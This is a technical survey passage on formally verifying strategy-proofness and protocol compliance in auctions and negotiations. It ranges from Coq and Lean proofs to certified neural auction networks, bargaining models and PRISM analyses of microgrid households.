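Work on financial exchanges has a similar focus. *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021) uses Coq to verify rules that match many buyers with many sellers, and extracts programs in OCaml and Haskell. Regulators require trades in these auctions to be fair, uniform and individually rational. "Individually rational" here means that no buyer pays more than its bid and no seller receives less than its asking price. This doesn't guarantee that those prices reflect what the traders think the shares are worth.

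The same work proves uniqueness results, which make automatic supervision possible. If the rules allow only one outcome in the respects that matter, a regulator can run the verified program on the same orders and compare its outcome with the exchange's. *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022) demonstrates such a checker on real data. The check examines what an exchange did on a particular day, so the exchange doesn't have to reveal or verify its own software.

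### Libraries of auction theory in Lean

Formalisation takes much less effort now that language models can write proofs. In June 2026, two independent projects, both called EconCSLib, presented libraries for the proof assistant Lean.

*EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a library built around shared definitions that human experts choose and check. It has more than 40,000 lines of code and over 1,300 theorems and lemmas, including results on the Vickrey auction, VCG-style mechanisms and Roger Myerson's revenue-maximising auction. AI tools were very effective at filling in short proofs and repairing them after a definition changed. They were less reliable at choosing definitions, and sometimes produced statements that didn't capture the intended idea.

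In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) has a language model translate a research paper's definitions, theorems and proofs into Lean. By July the library had 986,391 lines, with 20 papers fully formalised and 4 partly. Garg wrote none of the code. At list prices, the work on the first 13 papers and about 5 unfinished ones would have cost roughly $16,000.

One of the 20 is the 2007 paper by Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz on the keyword auctions used by search engines. The paper took 133,338 lines. These auctions are not strategy-proof, although they are called "generalized second-price" auctions. In the earlier example, the advertiser for whom a click is worth 1 earns more by bidding 0.70 than by bidding truthfully.

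Lean guarantees that the proofs are correct, so a person needs to check only that each theorem and definition in Lean means the same as in the paper. This is far less work than reading the proofs, but people had reviewed only 10 of the 27 statements in one paper, marking 2 as uncertain, and none in the other 23 papers, including the 26 statements in the keyword-auction paper. Language models also compare the statements, but they are part of the same system that wrote the translation and may repeat its mistakes. According to Garg, most errors so far have arisen in translating the statements, for example when the Lean version assumes something that the paper proves.

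The two libraries make opposite trade-offs between speed and human checking. For a certificate of truthfulness, the statement to check is short, containing only the strategy-proofness inequality and the definition of the auction. A careful reader who knows Lean could review both even if the proof ran to 100,000 lines.

### Automation, generality and code

The methods differ in how much people have to do, how many auctions one result covers and how close it comes to the software that runs the auction:

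| Method | Human work | Coverage | Link to running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, actual numbers | Model and assertion | One number of bidders, one range of bids | None |
| SPIN with abstraction | Also a proof that the abstraction is sound | Any number of bidders, any bids | None |
| SLK[F] and Probabilistic Strategy Logic | Model and formula | One finite model, possibly with several stages | None |
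| HOARe² | Program, conditions and a few hard proofs | Any number of agents, any valuations | Proof is about a program |
| Isabelle and Coq | Most of the proof | Any number of bidders, any bids | Can generate code |
| Lean with language models | Checking definitions and theorems | As general as the theorem | None in the two libraries' auction results |

The Isabelle proof of truthfulness covers the single-item Vickrey auction, but the generated code runs the combinatorial one. Closing this gap would take a proof like Barthe and colleagues' for VCG, showing that the combinatorial auction is truthful using the same definitions that produce the code. The generated program would also have to break ties and round prices exactly as the theorem assumes. Rounding can change who wins. If the program rounds bids of 2.4 and 2.3 down to 2 before comparing them, and ties go to the other bidder, the bidder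 who values the item at 2.4 loses by bidding truthfully. That bidder could have bid 3, won, and paid 2.

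## Truthfulness when the auction rule is a neural network

A person can read the second-price rule and see why truthful bidding is safe. When a neural network decides who wins and what they pay, the rule consists of thousands of numerical weights, and an auditor cannot learn anything about incentives by reading them.

### Why learn an auction?

Sellers usually want revenue, and the auction that raises the most depends on what they know about the bidders. Suppose a seller has one item and one bidder, whose valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. At a fixed price p, the item sells with probability 1 − p, so the average revenue is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. In 1981 Roger Myerson found the revenue-maximizing auction for a single item and any number of bidders with independent valuations.

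The problem is much harder with several items. With two such items and one bidder, selling them separately earns 0.5 on average. Selling them only as a bundle at a price p of up to 1 earns p(1 − p²/2), because p²/2 is the probability that the two valuations add up to less than p. The best bundle price is about 0.82, which earns 0.544. The optimal auction offers both the bundle and the single items, and earns about 0.55. For several bidders and several items, *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) reports only one known exact solution, which covers two items and valuations that take only two values.

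An older approach lists every combination of valuations and solves a linear program. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, tried this with two bidders, three items and five levels of valuation. The program had about 100,000 variables and 4 million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve.

### Training against regret

Dütting and colleagues proposed RegretNet, a pair of neural networks that each take all the bids as input. For each item, the allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder gets it. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the expected value of its allocation according to its bid. A truthful bidder therefore never pays more than the expected value of its allocation, so the auction is individually rational.

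Nothing in this design makes truthful bidding best, so the training penalises regret, the most that a bidder can gain by misreporting. In the notation used for strategy-proofness, a bidder's regret is

max over r of u(r, b | v) − u(v, b | v).

The rule is strategy-proof exactly when this regret is 0 for every bidder, every valuation v and all rival reports b. (Calibrated regret, which concerns sellers' prices over many rounds, is a different quantity.) In the small first-price auction with a truthful rival, bidder 1's regret is 2 if the valuations are 3 and 1. It is 1 if they are 2 and 1 or 3 and 2, and 0 in the other six cases. The average over all nine cases is 4/9. Under the second-price rule, bidder 1's regret is always 0.

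Training minimises the following sum, averaged over sampled valuations:

−revenue + Σ λᵢ × (bidder i's regret) + (ρ/2) × (total regret)².

The weights λᵢ grow while regret remains, so training mostly raises revenue at first and mostly removes regret later. To estimate regret, the program takes a misreport and improves it in 25 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the bidder's payoff. It then adjusts the networks to make that misreport less profitable.

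With one bidder and two items, RegretNet earned revenue of 0.554, slightly more than the 0.550 maximum for a strategy-proof auction. The excess comes from the small regret that remained, which averaged less than 0.001. The method also produced auctions for five bidders and ten items in under 13 hours.

### What a search for lies can miss

Regret is the most a bidder can gain by misreporting, so a search that tries only some misreports gives a lower bound on it. In the small first-price auction with valuations 3 and 1, a search that tries only a bid of 2 will put bidder 1's regret at 1 instead of 2. Sampling more misreports can raise the estimate, but it can't show that no better misreport exists.

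Gradient ascent from a random starting bid can also stall. One example is a rule for one bidder and one item in which a bid of b wins with probability a = max(0, 2b − 1) and the bidder pays a/2. With a valuation of 0.8, the bidder gets 0.18 by bidding truthfully and 0.30 by bidding 1, so its regret is 0.12. But every bid below 0.5 gives a payoff of 0, so the gradient at 0.3 is zero, and a search that starts there never moves and finds no profitable lie.

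This happens in practice. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, re-examined published auction networks with a stronger search. For three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder, they found:

| Network | Regret with the original search | Regret with the stronger search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
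| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's original test used a single random start per case, while RegretNet's used 1,000. RegretFormer's high revenue is also doubtful, because it is calculated from truthful bids in an auction where bidders can gain a lot by lying.

The stronger search first varies the report for one item at a time, then uses the best results as starting points for hill climbing. Trying 1,000 values for each of ten items takes 10,000 evaluations per bidder, whereas trying every combination would take 10³⁰. The first stage alone showed that a bidder in ALGnet could gain more by lying about one item than the published regret. RegretNet's figures mostly held up, but even the stronger search gives only a lower bound on regret.

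### From a search to a certificate

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, replaced the search with an exact calculation. It works for networks built from ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs x = max(0, z). The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix everyone's valuations and pick one bidder. Its bids become variables, and the other bidders report truthfully.
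2. Write each unit's z as a linear equation in the outputs of the previous layer.
3. For each unit, find bounds L < 0 < U on z and add a variable d that must be 0 or 1. Then require x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ Ud and x ≤ z − L(1 − d). These constraints force x = z if d is 1, and x = 0 if d is 0.
4. Maximise the bidder's payoff subject to all these constraints, and subtract its payoff from bidding truthfully.

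This is a mixed-integer program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The rule with a = max(0, 2b − 1) has one unit, with z = 2b − 1, L = −1 and U = 1. If d = 0, the payoff is 0. If d = 1, the payoff is 0.3(2b − 1), which reaches 0.30 at b = 1. Subtracting the truthful payoff of 0.18 gives a regret of exactly 0.12. This method needs no starting point, so it cannot get stuck at one.

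A network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of d values. Solvers avoid checking most of them by temporarily allowing fractional values of d. This gives an upper bound on the payoff for a whole group of combinations, and the solver can discard the group if the bound is no higher than the payoff of a solution it has already found.

Curry and colleagues had to change RegretNet to fit this format. Its allocation network ends with the softmax function, which uses exponentials, so they replaced it with sparsemax, which is made of linear pieces. The payment also didn't fit, because it multiplies two variables, the fraction and the reported value of the allocation. One version of their method uses a slower solver that can handle such products. In the other, the network outputs payments directly and is penalised for overcharging during training. This second version still overcharged truthful bidders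 in about 5% of cases, though by less than 0.01. They also trained some networks to keep each unit's z on one side of zero, where the unit needs no d. With one bidder and two items, this cut the average solving time from 25.6 to 7.2 seconds.

| Auction | Average certified regret | Average time per certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 0.004–0.019 | 0.03–26 seconds |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.011–0.017 | 2–17 seconds |
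| 3 bidders, 2 items | 0.021 | 5 seconds |
| 2 bidders, 3 items | 0.034 | 161 seconds |
| 3 bidders, 3 items | 0.024 | 72 seconds |

In the two smallest settings, the usual search found on average between 53% and 84% of the certified regret. The range covers different versions of the network. A few combinations of valuations had a regret of about 0.1, far above the mean.

Each certificate covers one bidder at one combination of valuations. The experiments covered 1,000 random combinations in the smaller settings and 250 in the larger ones, so the method accounts for every possible lie but only a sample of valuations. Treating the valuations as variables would reintroduce products of variables, because a payoff multiplies valuations by allocations. Solvers also use rounded arithmetic, and the program's outputs differed from the network's by about 10⁻⁶. That difference is negligible for an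 auctioneer, but the resulting guarantee is weaker than a proof assistant's.

### Checking monotonicity instead

For a single item, verification can cover all valuations at once. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) does this with a theorem of Myerson's. An allocation rule is monotone if a winner who raises its bid still wins when the other bids stay the same. The theorem implies that if the rule is deterministic and losers pay nothing, some payments make it strategy-proof exactly when it is monotone. The winner must pay the lowest bid that would still have won.

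If the rule is monotone, the other bids determine a price for each bidder. A bidder who bids above this price wins and pays it. Truthful bidding is therefore dominant for the same reason as under the second-price rule, where the price is the highest rival bid.

Suppose the rule isn't monotone, so that some bidder wins with a bid of b but loses with a higher bid b′. Let p be the bidder's payment when it bids b. A bidder with valuation b must not prefer to lose, so p ≤ b. A bidder with valuation b′ must not gain by reporting b, so p ≥ b′. These can't both be true, because b′ is greater than b.

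If the highest bid wins, the lowest winning bid equals the highest rival bid, and the theorem yields the second-price rule. The first-price rule has the same monotone allocation but the wrong payments. A checker can therefore verify only that the allocation is monotone and compute the right payments afterwards.

### Train, verify, repair

Guo and colleagues study bidders with correlated valuations, as when all of them are guessing at the same resale price. With three or more such bidders, even approximating the best auction is NP-hard. For independent bidders, Myerson's solution scores each bidder by its virtual valuation, x − (1 − F(x))/f(x), where x is its bid, F(x) is the probability of a valuation below x, and f is the density. The highest score wins, unless all are negative. For valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is 2x − 1, which turns positive at 0.5, the best price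 in the one-bidder example. (Some distributions require an extra smoothing step.)

When bidders' values are correlated, a higher bid also changes what the seller infers about the rivals. It may raise a rival's score above the bidder's own, so that the bidder loses the auction by bidding more. This "greedy" rule is then not monotone, but its theoretical revenue is still an upper bound on the revenue of any strategy-proof auction of this type.

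The new method starts from a greedy rule with a slightly different score, called marginal profit, and turns it into a strategy-proof auction:

1. **Train.** A network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units learns to imitate the greedy rule on random bids. It outputs a score for each bidder and one for "no sale", and the highest score wins.
2. **Verify.** For each bidder i and each other possible winner j, a mixed-integer program contains two copies of the network with the same bids except for i's. It looks for bids at which i wins in the first copy but j wins in the second, where i bids more, and it maximises the difference between i's two bids. With n bidders there are n² programs. If none finds a positive difference, the rule is monotone for all bids between 0 and 1.
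3. **Retrain.** If a program does find one, it returns the offending bids, and further training penalises the network for them. Alternatively, training can start again from new random weights.
4. **Repair.** If violations remain, the auctioneer runs further programs once the bids are in. Holding the other bids fixed, they find the highest bid at which the apparent winner would lose. Its price must be at least that high, and if it bid less, the item stays unsold. This makes any network's allocation monotone.
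5. **Set the price.** The auctioneer raises the winner's price further if that increases expected revenue. The increase depends only on the other bids, so truthful bidding remains dominant.

The network's small size helps because the greedy rule's violations tend to occupy small regions of the bid space, and a network with 40 hidden units can't reproduce such fine detail. With two bidders, a single training run produced a monotone network for all but two distributions. With three to five bidders, at least 6 of every 10 runs succeeded without repair or retraining on counterexamples.

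Guo and colleagues tested the method on 65 distributions: 40 random ones, 7 built from magic squares, 12 designed to be difficult, 3 drawn from real markets and 3 given by smooth formulas. The table shows how far average revenue fell below the upper bound in the main groups:

| Distributions | New method | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders (17) | 0.26% | 2.7%, RegretNet with verification |
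| 3 bidders (10) | 0.36% | 3.6%, RegretNet with verification |
| 4 bidders (10) | 0.78% | 3.2%, standard auctions |
| 5 bidders (10) | 0.87% | 2.4%, standard auctions |
| Real markets (3) | 2.0% | 22%, second-price with a minimum price |

The main comparison, 0.26% against 2.7%, covers only the 17 distributions in the first row. The RegretNet baseline is a single-item version that the researchers made exactly strategy-proof with their own checks. They gave it the same number of training steps although its networks are larger, and they suggest it may need more training. The real-market results are also based partly on a small sample, as the eBay distribution comes from 13 auctions between the same two bidders.

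Two of the difficult distributions needed the whole method. On one of them, the best monotone network from 100 runs without repair or retraining on counterexamples earned 3.4% less than the upper bound. With both techniques, the gap was 1.0%.

The seller has to know the distribution of valuations to train the network, but the proof of strategy-proofness doesn't depend on that distribution. If the seller's estimate is wrong, the auction earns less revenue, but truthful bidding is still dominant.

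### The limits of size

Verifying the five-bidder RegretNet baseline, whose allocation network has two hidden layers of 50 units, took between 21 and 100 minutes. For the smaller networks, Guo and colleagues report only how long complete trials took in their most demanding experiments, which was between a few minutes and six hours. The slow trials were the ones that simulated the repair step on 10,000 auctions. All of these networks are very small even for auction design, and far smaller than a language model.

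The method extends to several identical items if each bidder wants only one. When the items differ, a bid is a list of numbers, and Myerson's test is not enough. Wang and colleagues' GemNet handles these auctions by building truthfulness into the auction rule. Each bidder faces a menu of bundles and prices that may depend on the others' bids but not on its own, and receives the best option according to its bid. A bidder can't improve its menu by lying, so bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy.

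The proof must then show that two bidders never choose the same item. After training, mixed-integer programs adjust prices on a grid of valuations until clashing options are unattractive. A safety margin, based on how fast the network's outputs can change, covers the valuations between grid points. Wang and colleagues tested auctions with up to 8 bidders and 10 items, and GemNet earned slightly less revenue than RegretNet, which is only approximately strategy-proof.

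For networks already in use, *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu et al., 2026) argues that formal verification struggles to scale and examines the network's internal features instead. In one auction network, it identifies 165 features that reliably shift outcomes such as revenue. Amplifying 26 of these significantly increased regret, and amplifying 17 reduced it. This can help a designer find where an incentive to lie comes from, but the paper measures regret by searching, so its regret figures are also lower bounds.

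### Proofs about a stand-in

Guo and colleagues also propose using networks to verify mechanisms that exist as formulas or code. An auditor would train a small network to imitate the mechanism and then verify the network.

A proof about a network doesn't automatically apply to the auction rule it was trained to imitate. When researchers simplified the second-price auction for the model checker SPIN, they proved by hand that the simplified version was faithful. A trained network comes with no such proof. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the greedy rule was not monotone for most distributions, yet networks trained to imitate it passed the check. An auditor who relied on those networks to assess the greedy rule would have wrongly approved it.

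Close agreement on sampled bids doesn't solve this. Guo and colleagues searched for distributions on which the greedy rule would differ as much as possible from an optimal strategy-proof auction, and the two still differed on at most 3.5% of bid combinations. A stand-in could therefore match the original on almost all bid combinations without reproducing any of its violations of truthfulness.

A proven limit on the stand-in's error would also limit the original's regret. If, for every valuation and all possible bids, a bidder's payoff in the original differs from its payoff in the stand-in by at most e, then a lie can yield at most e more in the original and the truth at most e less. The original's regret is therefore at most the stand-in's regret plus 2e. For example, if e is 0.01 and the stand-in is strategy-proof, no bidder can gain more than 0.02 by lying in the original. But proving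 such a limit requires analysing the original code, which the stand-in was supposed to avoid.

The difficulty does not arise if the seller runs the verified network itself as the auction. Counterexamples are useful even if the seller runs the original program instead, because an auditor can test the same bids on that program. If a winning bidder would lose there by bidding more, the original is not strategy-proof, however poorly the network imitates it.

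## Whether it pays to keep to a negotiation protocol

An auctioneer can adjust the rules until truthful bidding is safe. Two programs that negotiate with each other often have only a protocol, which lays down who may send which message and when. Each owner can still run a program that ignores it. People who call a negotiation protocol "correct" may have any of four properties in mind:

| Property | Statement | What the check needs |
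|---|---|---|
| Termination | On every path, there is eventually a deal or a breakdown | The protocol's possible runs |
| Agreement | On every path, the two sides never record different deals | The protocol's possible runs |
| Individual rationality | No side ends up with less than walking away would give it | Payoffs and strategies |
| No profitable deviation | No side gains by breaking the protocol while the other keeps to it | Payoffs and strategies |

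Termination and agreement are ordinary temporal properties, so a model checker can test them without knowing what any deal is worth. To test individual rationality, it must compare a deal with the value of walking away. Individual rationality also depends on strategies, because a buyer that is free to refuse bad offers may still run a program that accepts them. The absence of profitable deviations is harder to check, because the model checker must compare the run in which everybody complies with every run that one side could cause by deviating.

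A protocol can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a machine is worth 10 to a buyer, and its owner won't sell for less than 4. If the seller names a price and the buyer's program must accept it, the talks end and both sides record the same deal, but the buyer may have to pay 12. Suppose instead that each side reports its limit, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's limit is at least the seller's. Honest reports give a price of 7, and an honest trader never trades at a loss. But a buyer who reports 6 instead of 10 pays only 5. In alternating offers without a deadline, each side can refuse every bad offer, but the talks may never end.

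### Agreement between two machines

Even agreement can be hard to reach. ASML, which makes lithography machines, needed two software components to decide jointly what to do with a pair of chucks that hold silicon wafers. If both components propose to swap the chucks, the machine swaps them. If either proposes to flush them, for instance because a wafer is damaged, the other has to give way. ASML's designers wanted both components to run the same algorithm, with no central decision-maker. Groote and Willemse (2020), in *A Symmetric Protocol to Establish Service Level Agreements*, report that model checking refuted every solution proposed, and ASML eventually settled for a central decision-maker.

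Groote and Willemse then tried to prove that no symmetric protocol could work. Their proof left one case open, and that case led them to a protocol that does. It handles any number of ordered service levels, with "flush" and "swap" as the case of two. Each side proposes levels, and can only move downwards, until the proposals match. They set four requirements:

- a side agrees only to a level that it has proposed in the same round;
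- once a side has proposed a level, it can't agree to a higher one that it proposes only later in the round;
- both sides agree on the same level in the same round;
- once both have proposed the same level, they eventually reach an agreement, unless somebody keeps sending redundant proposals or fails to match the other side's lowest one.

Much of the difficulty comes from message delays. One side may have started the next round while the other is still finishing the previous one, so a checker has to compare the two sides' results round by round rather than moment by moment. Groote and Willemse had assumed that, with two service levels, a queue would never hold more than three messages, but the model allowed seven, from three different rounds.

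Verification showed that the protocol meets all four requirements for up to five levels. The model has 233 states with one level and about 176 million with five, which merging states that behave alike reduces to 388. A cruder way of merging states had hidden the deadlocks in several faulty designs, making them look reasonable. The protocol has not been proved correct for every number of levels.

None of the requirements involves a payoff. This is harmless inside one machine, where both components belong to the same owner, but it would matter between a customer and a service provider. If either side opens with the lowest level, the round can end only at that level or without an agreement. A provider that prefers to deliver cheap service could open this way every time without breaking any rule.

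### Alternating offers with and without a deadline

In Rubinstein's bargaining model, payoffs are part of the problem. If a share received one round later is worth 0.9 times as much to both players, the first proposer keeps 0.526 of the pie and offers 0.474. Neither player gains by departing from this plan:

- If the responder refuses, it can keep 0.526 in the next round, which is worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 now. It already has an offer of that size.
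- If the proposer demands more, the responder refuses. The proposer then gets 0.474 one round later, which is worth 0.426 now instead of 0.526.

Every later turn is the same apart from who proposes, so the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Ordinary Nash equilibrium allows many other splits. For example, player 2 might insist on 0.8 at every turn and player 1 might always give in, since player 1 can do no better against that strategy. But if player 1 offered 0.75, player 2 would have to refuse it to get 0.8 a round later, which is worth only 0.72. Subgame perfection rules out threats like this.

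A model checker that lists states needs a finite model, and the obvious way to get one is to add a deadline. Whoever makes the last offer can then keep the whole pie, because a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. One round earlier, the proposer must offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1. In general, the first proposer's share with n rounds is 1 minus 0.9 times its share with n − 1 rounds:

| Number of rounds | First proposer's share |
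|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.524 |
| 51 | 0.529 |
| No deadline | 0.526 |

The second player has the advantage when there are ten rounds, and the first player has it when there are eleven. Anyone who adds a deadline only to make the model finite should therefore check whether the result changes when the deadline moves by one round.

### Programs with provable equilibria

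Another approach is to write the negotiation as a program and prove a theorem about it. Pauly (2018), in *Programming and Verifying Subgame-Perfect Mechanisms*, adds one instruction to a small programming language. The instruction lets one player, or several at once, choose values for variables. Auctions, votes and alternating offers can then be written as short programs.

Pauly reasons about games written as programs, using triples of the form {P} program {Q}, which Tony Hoare introduced for ordinary software. Hoare's triple means that if P holds at the start and the program stops, Q holds at the end. In Pauly's version, Q assigns outcomes, such as payoffs, to the final states, and P gives the outcome claimed for each starting state. The triple is true if, for each starting state, the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the claimed outcome.

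One of Pauly's examples adapts the judgment of Solomon to a painting that two women, Anne and Bess, both claim. Suppose the painting is worth 10 to its rightful owner and 4 to the other woman, and the judge doesn't know who the owner is. The judge asks Anne whether the painting is hers. If she says no, Bess gets it. If she says yes, the judge asks Bess, and Anne gets it if Bess says no. If both claim it, Bess gets the painting but pays 7, and Anne pays a fine of 1.

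The proof starts from the last decision:

- If Anne is the owner, Bess would get 4 − 7 = −3 by claiming the painting, so she says no. Anne can therefore safely say yes.
- If Bess is the owner, she would get 10 − 7 = 3 by claiming it, so she would say yes. Anne would only lose 1 by making a false claim, so she says no.

In both cases the owner gets the painting and nobody pays anything.

Pauly also proves that when two bidders in a descending auction know each other's valuations, there is an equilibrium in which the bidder with the higher valuation waits until the price has fallen to the other's valuation and then buys. The attempt to prove this revealed two missing conditions. The starting price must be at least the lower valuation, and the lower valuation must be above 0. If the valuations are 5 and 0 and the price falls in whole units, the winner has to pay at least 1, so the claimed price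 of 0 is impossible.

Like a positive answer to E-Nash, these triples establish that a good equilibrium exists but don't rule out bad ones. They also don't establish termination, and a proof may assign any outcome to a run that never ends. This is a serious gap for bargaining, where the players' behaviour depends on how bad endless disagreement would be. Pauly writes the alternating-offers protocol as a program but doesn't verify it. The program would need a round counter before its payoffs could include discounting.

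The rules also never prove anything false about Nash equilibrium, but they can't prove everything that is true. They split a program into parts and require an equilibrium in each. A Nash equilibrium of the whole program can include foolish plans off the path of play, so its plan for a later part need not be an equilibrium of that part.

### Bargaining by fixed rules

In *Automated Game Analysis via Probabilistic Model Checking*, Ballarini, Fisher and Wooldridge (2005) used PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, to study bargainers who follow simple rules of thumb. In their model, a buyer and a seller bargain over a price between 10,000 and 11,000. The buyer starts at the bottom and raises its offer each round, while the seller starts at the top and comes down. Each accepts the other's current offer with a probability that grows as the offer improves. For instance, the seller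 accepts an offer of 10,500 with a probability of about 5%.

Since every move is either fixed or random, the model is a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for what comes next. PRISM can therefore calculate the probability of a deal at each price instead of estimating it from trial runs. When both sides conceded at a constant rate, the expected prices were:

| Buyer raises its offer by | Seller lowers its offer by | Expected price |
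|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10,498 |
| 50 | 10 | 10,692 |
| 100 | 10 | 10,804 |

A buyer who concedes ten times as fast as the seller pays about 300 more than one who matches the seller's pace. For strategies that change speed partway through, a shorter period of fast concessions gave a better price. *Alternating Offers Protocol*, the researchers' account of the model on PRISM's website, advises conceding slowly and keeping any fast phase short.

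The advice holds only among the strategies that Ballarini and colleagues tried, and a bargainer might do better with another. They also compare the strategies only on price, although they assume that both sides value time. If each round of delay reduced a deal's value by 10%, as in the pie example, seven extra rounds would more than halve it. Song, Hao and colleagues come closer to a test for profitable deviation in *Improved EGT-based Robustness Analysis of Negotiation Strategies in Multi-agent Systems*, which uses model checking to analyse whether agents would have an incentive to choose one negotiation strategy over others.

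### Checking the agent's own program

A proof about a model of an agent does not show that the agent's code matches the model. Webster, Dennis and Fisher (2009), in *Model-Checking Auctions, Coalitions and Trust*, avoided this gap by checking the programs of auction agents directly. They wrote the agents in Gwendolen, a belief-desire-intention language, in which the programmer specifies an agent's initial beliefs, its goals and its plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a list of steps. For example, one bidder's goal is to place a bid, and its only plan is to send the auctioneer a bid of 150 unless it has already done so.

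The checker runs these programs on a special Java virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try a different order of events. The main property checked was that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won. The check took 55 seconds with two bidders and 66 minutes with four. The larger system had only 1,706 states, but each step between states is slow because the virtual machine executes a lot of code.

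In more elaborate versions, bidders can pool their money, so an agent with 100 and another with 150 can outbid a rival who offers 200. Webster and colleagues verified that the agent that forms the coalition eventually believes it has won. In one version, an agent also stops trusting a coalition partner after they lose together. The slowest check, with four bidders and two coalitions, took 2 hours and 17 minutes.

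These proofs cover only the bids written into the programs. In the simplest version, the auctioneer doesn't compare bids. Its program names whoever bid 200 as the winner, which is correct for bids of 100, 150 and 200 but not in general. The property also concerns what the bidder believes, and these bidders believe whatever they are told, so a dishonest auctioneer could make the property hold for a bidder that had lost. And since the programs contain no payoffs or alternative strategies, the check can't show an owner whether 150 was a sensible bid. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, later made it possible to export models of such programs to SPIN and PRISM, which can check a wider range of properties.

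### Households that ignore the limit

Researchers have tested whether it pays to deviate from a protocol for sharing electricity in a microgrid, a neighbourhood that meets its own demand from local sources such as wind and sun. Households in a microgrid need to avoid using power all at once, and Hildmann and Saffre proposed a simple protocol for this in 2011. At each time step, a manager contacts one household at random. If the household has a new load to run, such as a washing machine, it checks the current cost. It runs the load if the cost is below an agreed limit, but only with an agreed probability if the cost is above it.

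The cost of running a load for one step equals the number of loads running during that step. Three simultaneous loads therefore cost 3 each, or 9 in total. In Hildmann and Saffre's simulations, peak demand and total cost fell substantially, but every simulated household followed the protocol.

In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues allowed some households to break the protocol. Their model covers two to seven households over three days, with 16 time steps per day. Loads last between one and four steps, and the cost limit is 1.5. The cost includes the new load, so one load already running is enough to exceed the limit. In each step, a household with a running load gets a value of 1 divided by the number of loads running, and other households get 0.

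A single step shows where the temptation comes from. Suppose a neighbour's load is running when a household receives a new load that lasts one step. The agreed probability is 0.8 in the three-household code on PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* page. A household that holds back loses the load altogether in this model, since it can't postpone it. The values for that step are:

| | Household's expected value | Neighbour's expected value |
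|---|---|---|
| Household follows the protocol | 0.8 × ½ = 0.4 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.6 |
| Household always runs its load | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The household gains 0.1 and leaves its neighbour worse off. But running a load now also affects later steps, and other households may break the protocol too, so the effect over three days is too complicated to work out by hand.

### Adding probabilities and rewards to ATL

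To calculate it, Chen and colleagues developed rPATL, a version of ATL with probabilities and rewards, and PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM that checks it. Like ATL, the logic describes what a group can achieve whatever everybody else does. It adds two kinds of formula:

- ⟨⟨buyer⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [eventually deal] means that the buyer has a strategy that makes a deal at least 90% likely;
- ⟨⟨household 1⟩⟩ Rmax=? [eventually the three days are over] stands for the highest expected total reward that household 1 can guarantee over the three days.

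The checker treats the group as one player and all other agents that have choices as a single opponent. It repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value, using the highest value among the available actions where the group moves, the lowest where the opponent moves, and the average where chance decides. Agents with fixed programs have no choices, so the checker treats them as part of the environment. It can therefore calculate what one household could gain by deviating while the others comply.

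Chen and colleagues calculated the expected value per household when every household follows the protocol, with the agreed probability set optimally. They then let groups of different sizes ignore the limit. A household that ignored it alone or in a small group could guarantee itself a higher expected value than members of any larger group could. They conclude that users may have a strong incentive to deviate, but give the amounts only in graphs.

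The size of the advantage depends on how one measures a group's value. Chen and colleagues define it as the sum of the members' values. When any member's load is running, the code on PRISM's website instead gives the group a single reward of 1 divided by the total number of running loads. If two members' loads are the only ones running, the sum is 1 but the code gives ½. The two measures agree for a single household but can give different results when one compares that household with a larger group, so a certificate should include the exact definition.

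### The penalty and its guarantee

Chen and colleagues then changed the protocol so that the manager could cancel one load per step whenever the cost exceeded the limit. In the one-step example, a household that runs its load regardless gets 0 instead of 0.5 if the manager cancels the load. When they repeated the analysis, cooperation among all the households was now the best option, and small groups could no longer guarantee themselves more by deviating.

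That result depends on how the model treats the manager. In the code, the manager can cancel any household's load or none at all. It is outside every group of households, so the checker tests each group against the manager behavior that is worst for that group. The analysis therefore proves that households are no longer guaranteed a gain from deviating, but it doesn't prove that they will lose. If a real manager never cancelled anything, the old incentive would remain. A manager could also cancel the load of a household that had followed the protocol, since the protocol sometimes allows loads above the limit. A stronger guarantee would require fixing a rule for which load the manager cancels and then running the check again.

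The method is also limited to small neighbourhoods, because state explosion prevented Chen and colleagues from analysing more than seven households. The model has about 744,000 states with five households and 6.2 million with seven. PRISM-games took about three and a half minutes to build the largest model and nearly 18 minutes to check one property of it.

### Simultaneous moves and shared signals

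The manager contacts one household at a time, so the microgrid fits a turn-based model. Sealed bids and posted prices don't fit it, because players choose without seeing each other's moves. Treating everyone outside the group as an opponent is also too pessimistic for a negotiation in which both sides want a deal.

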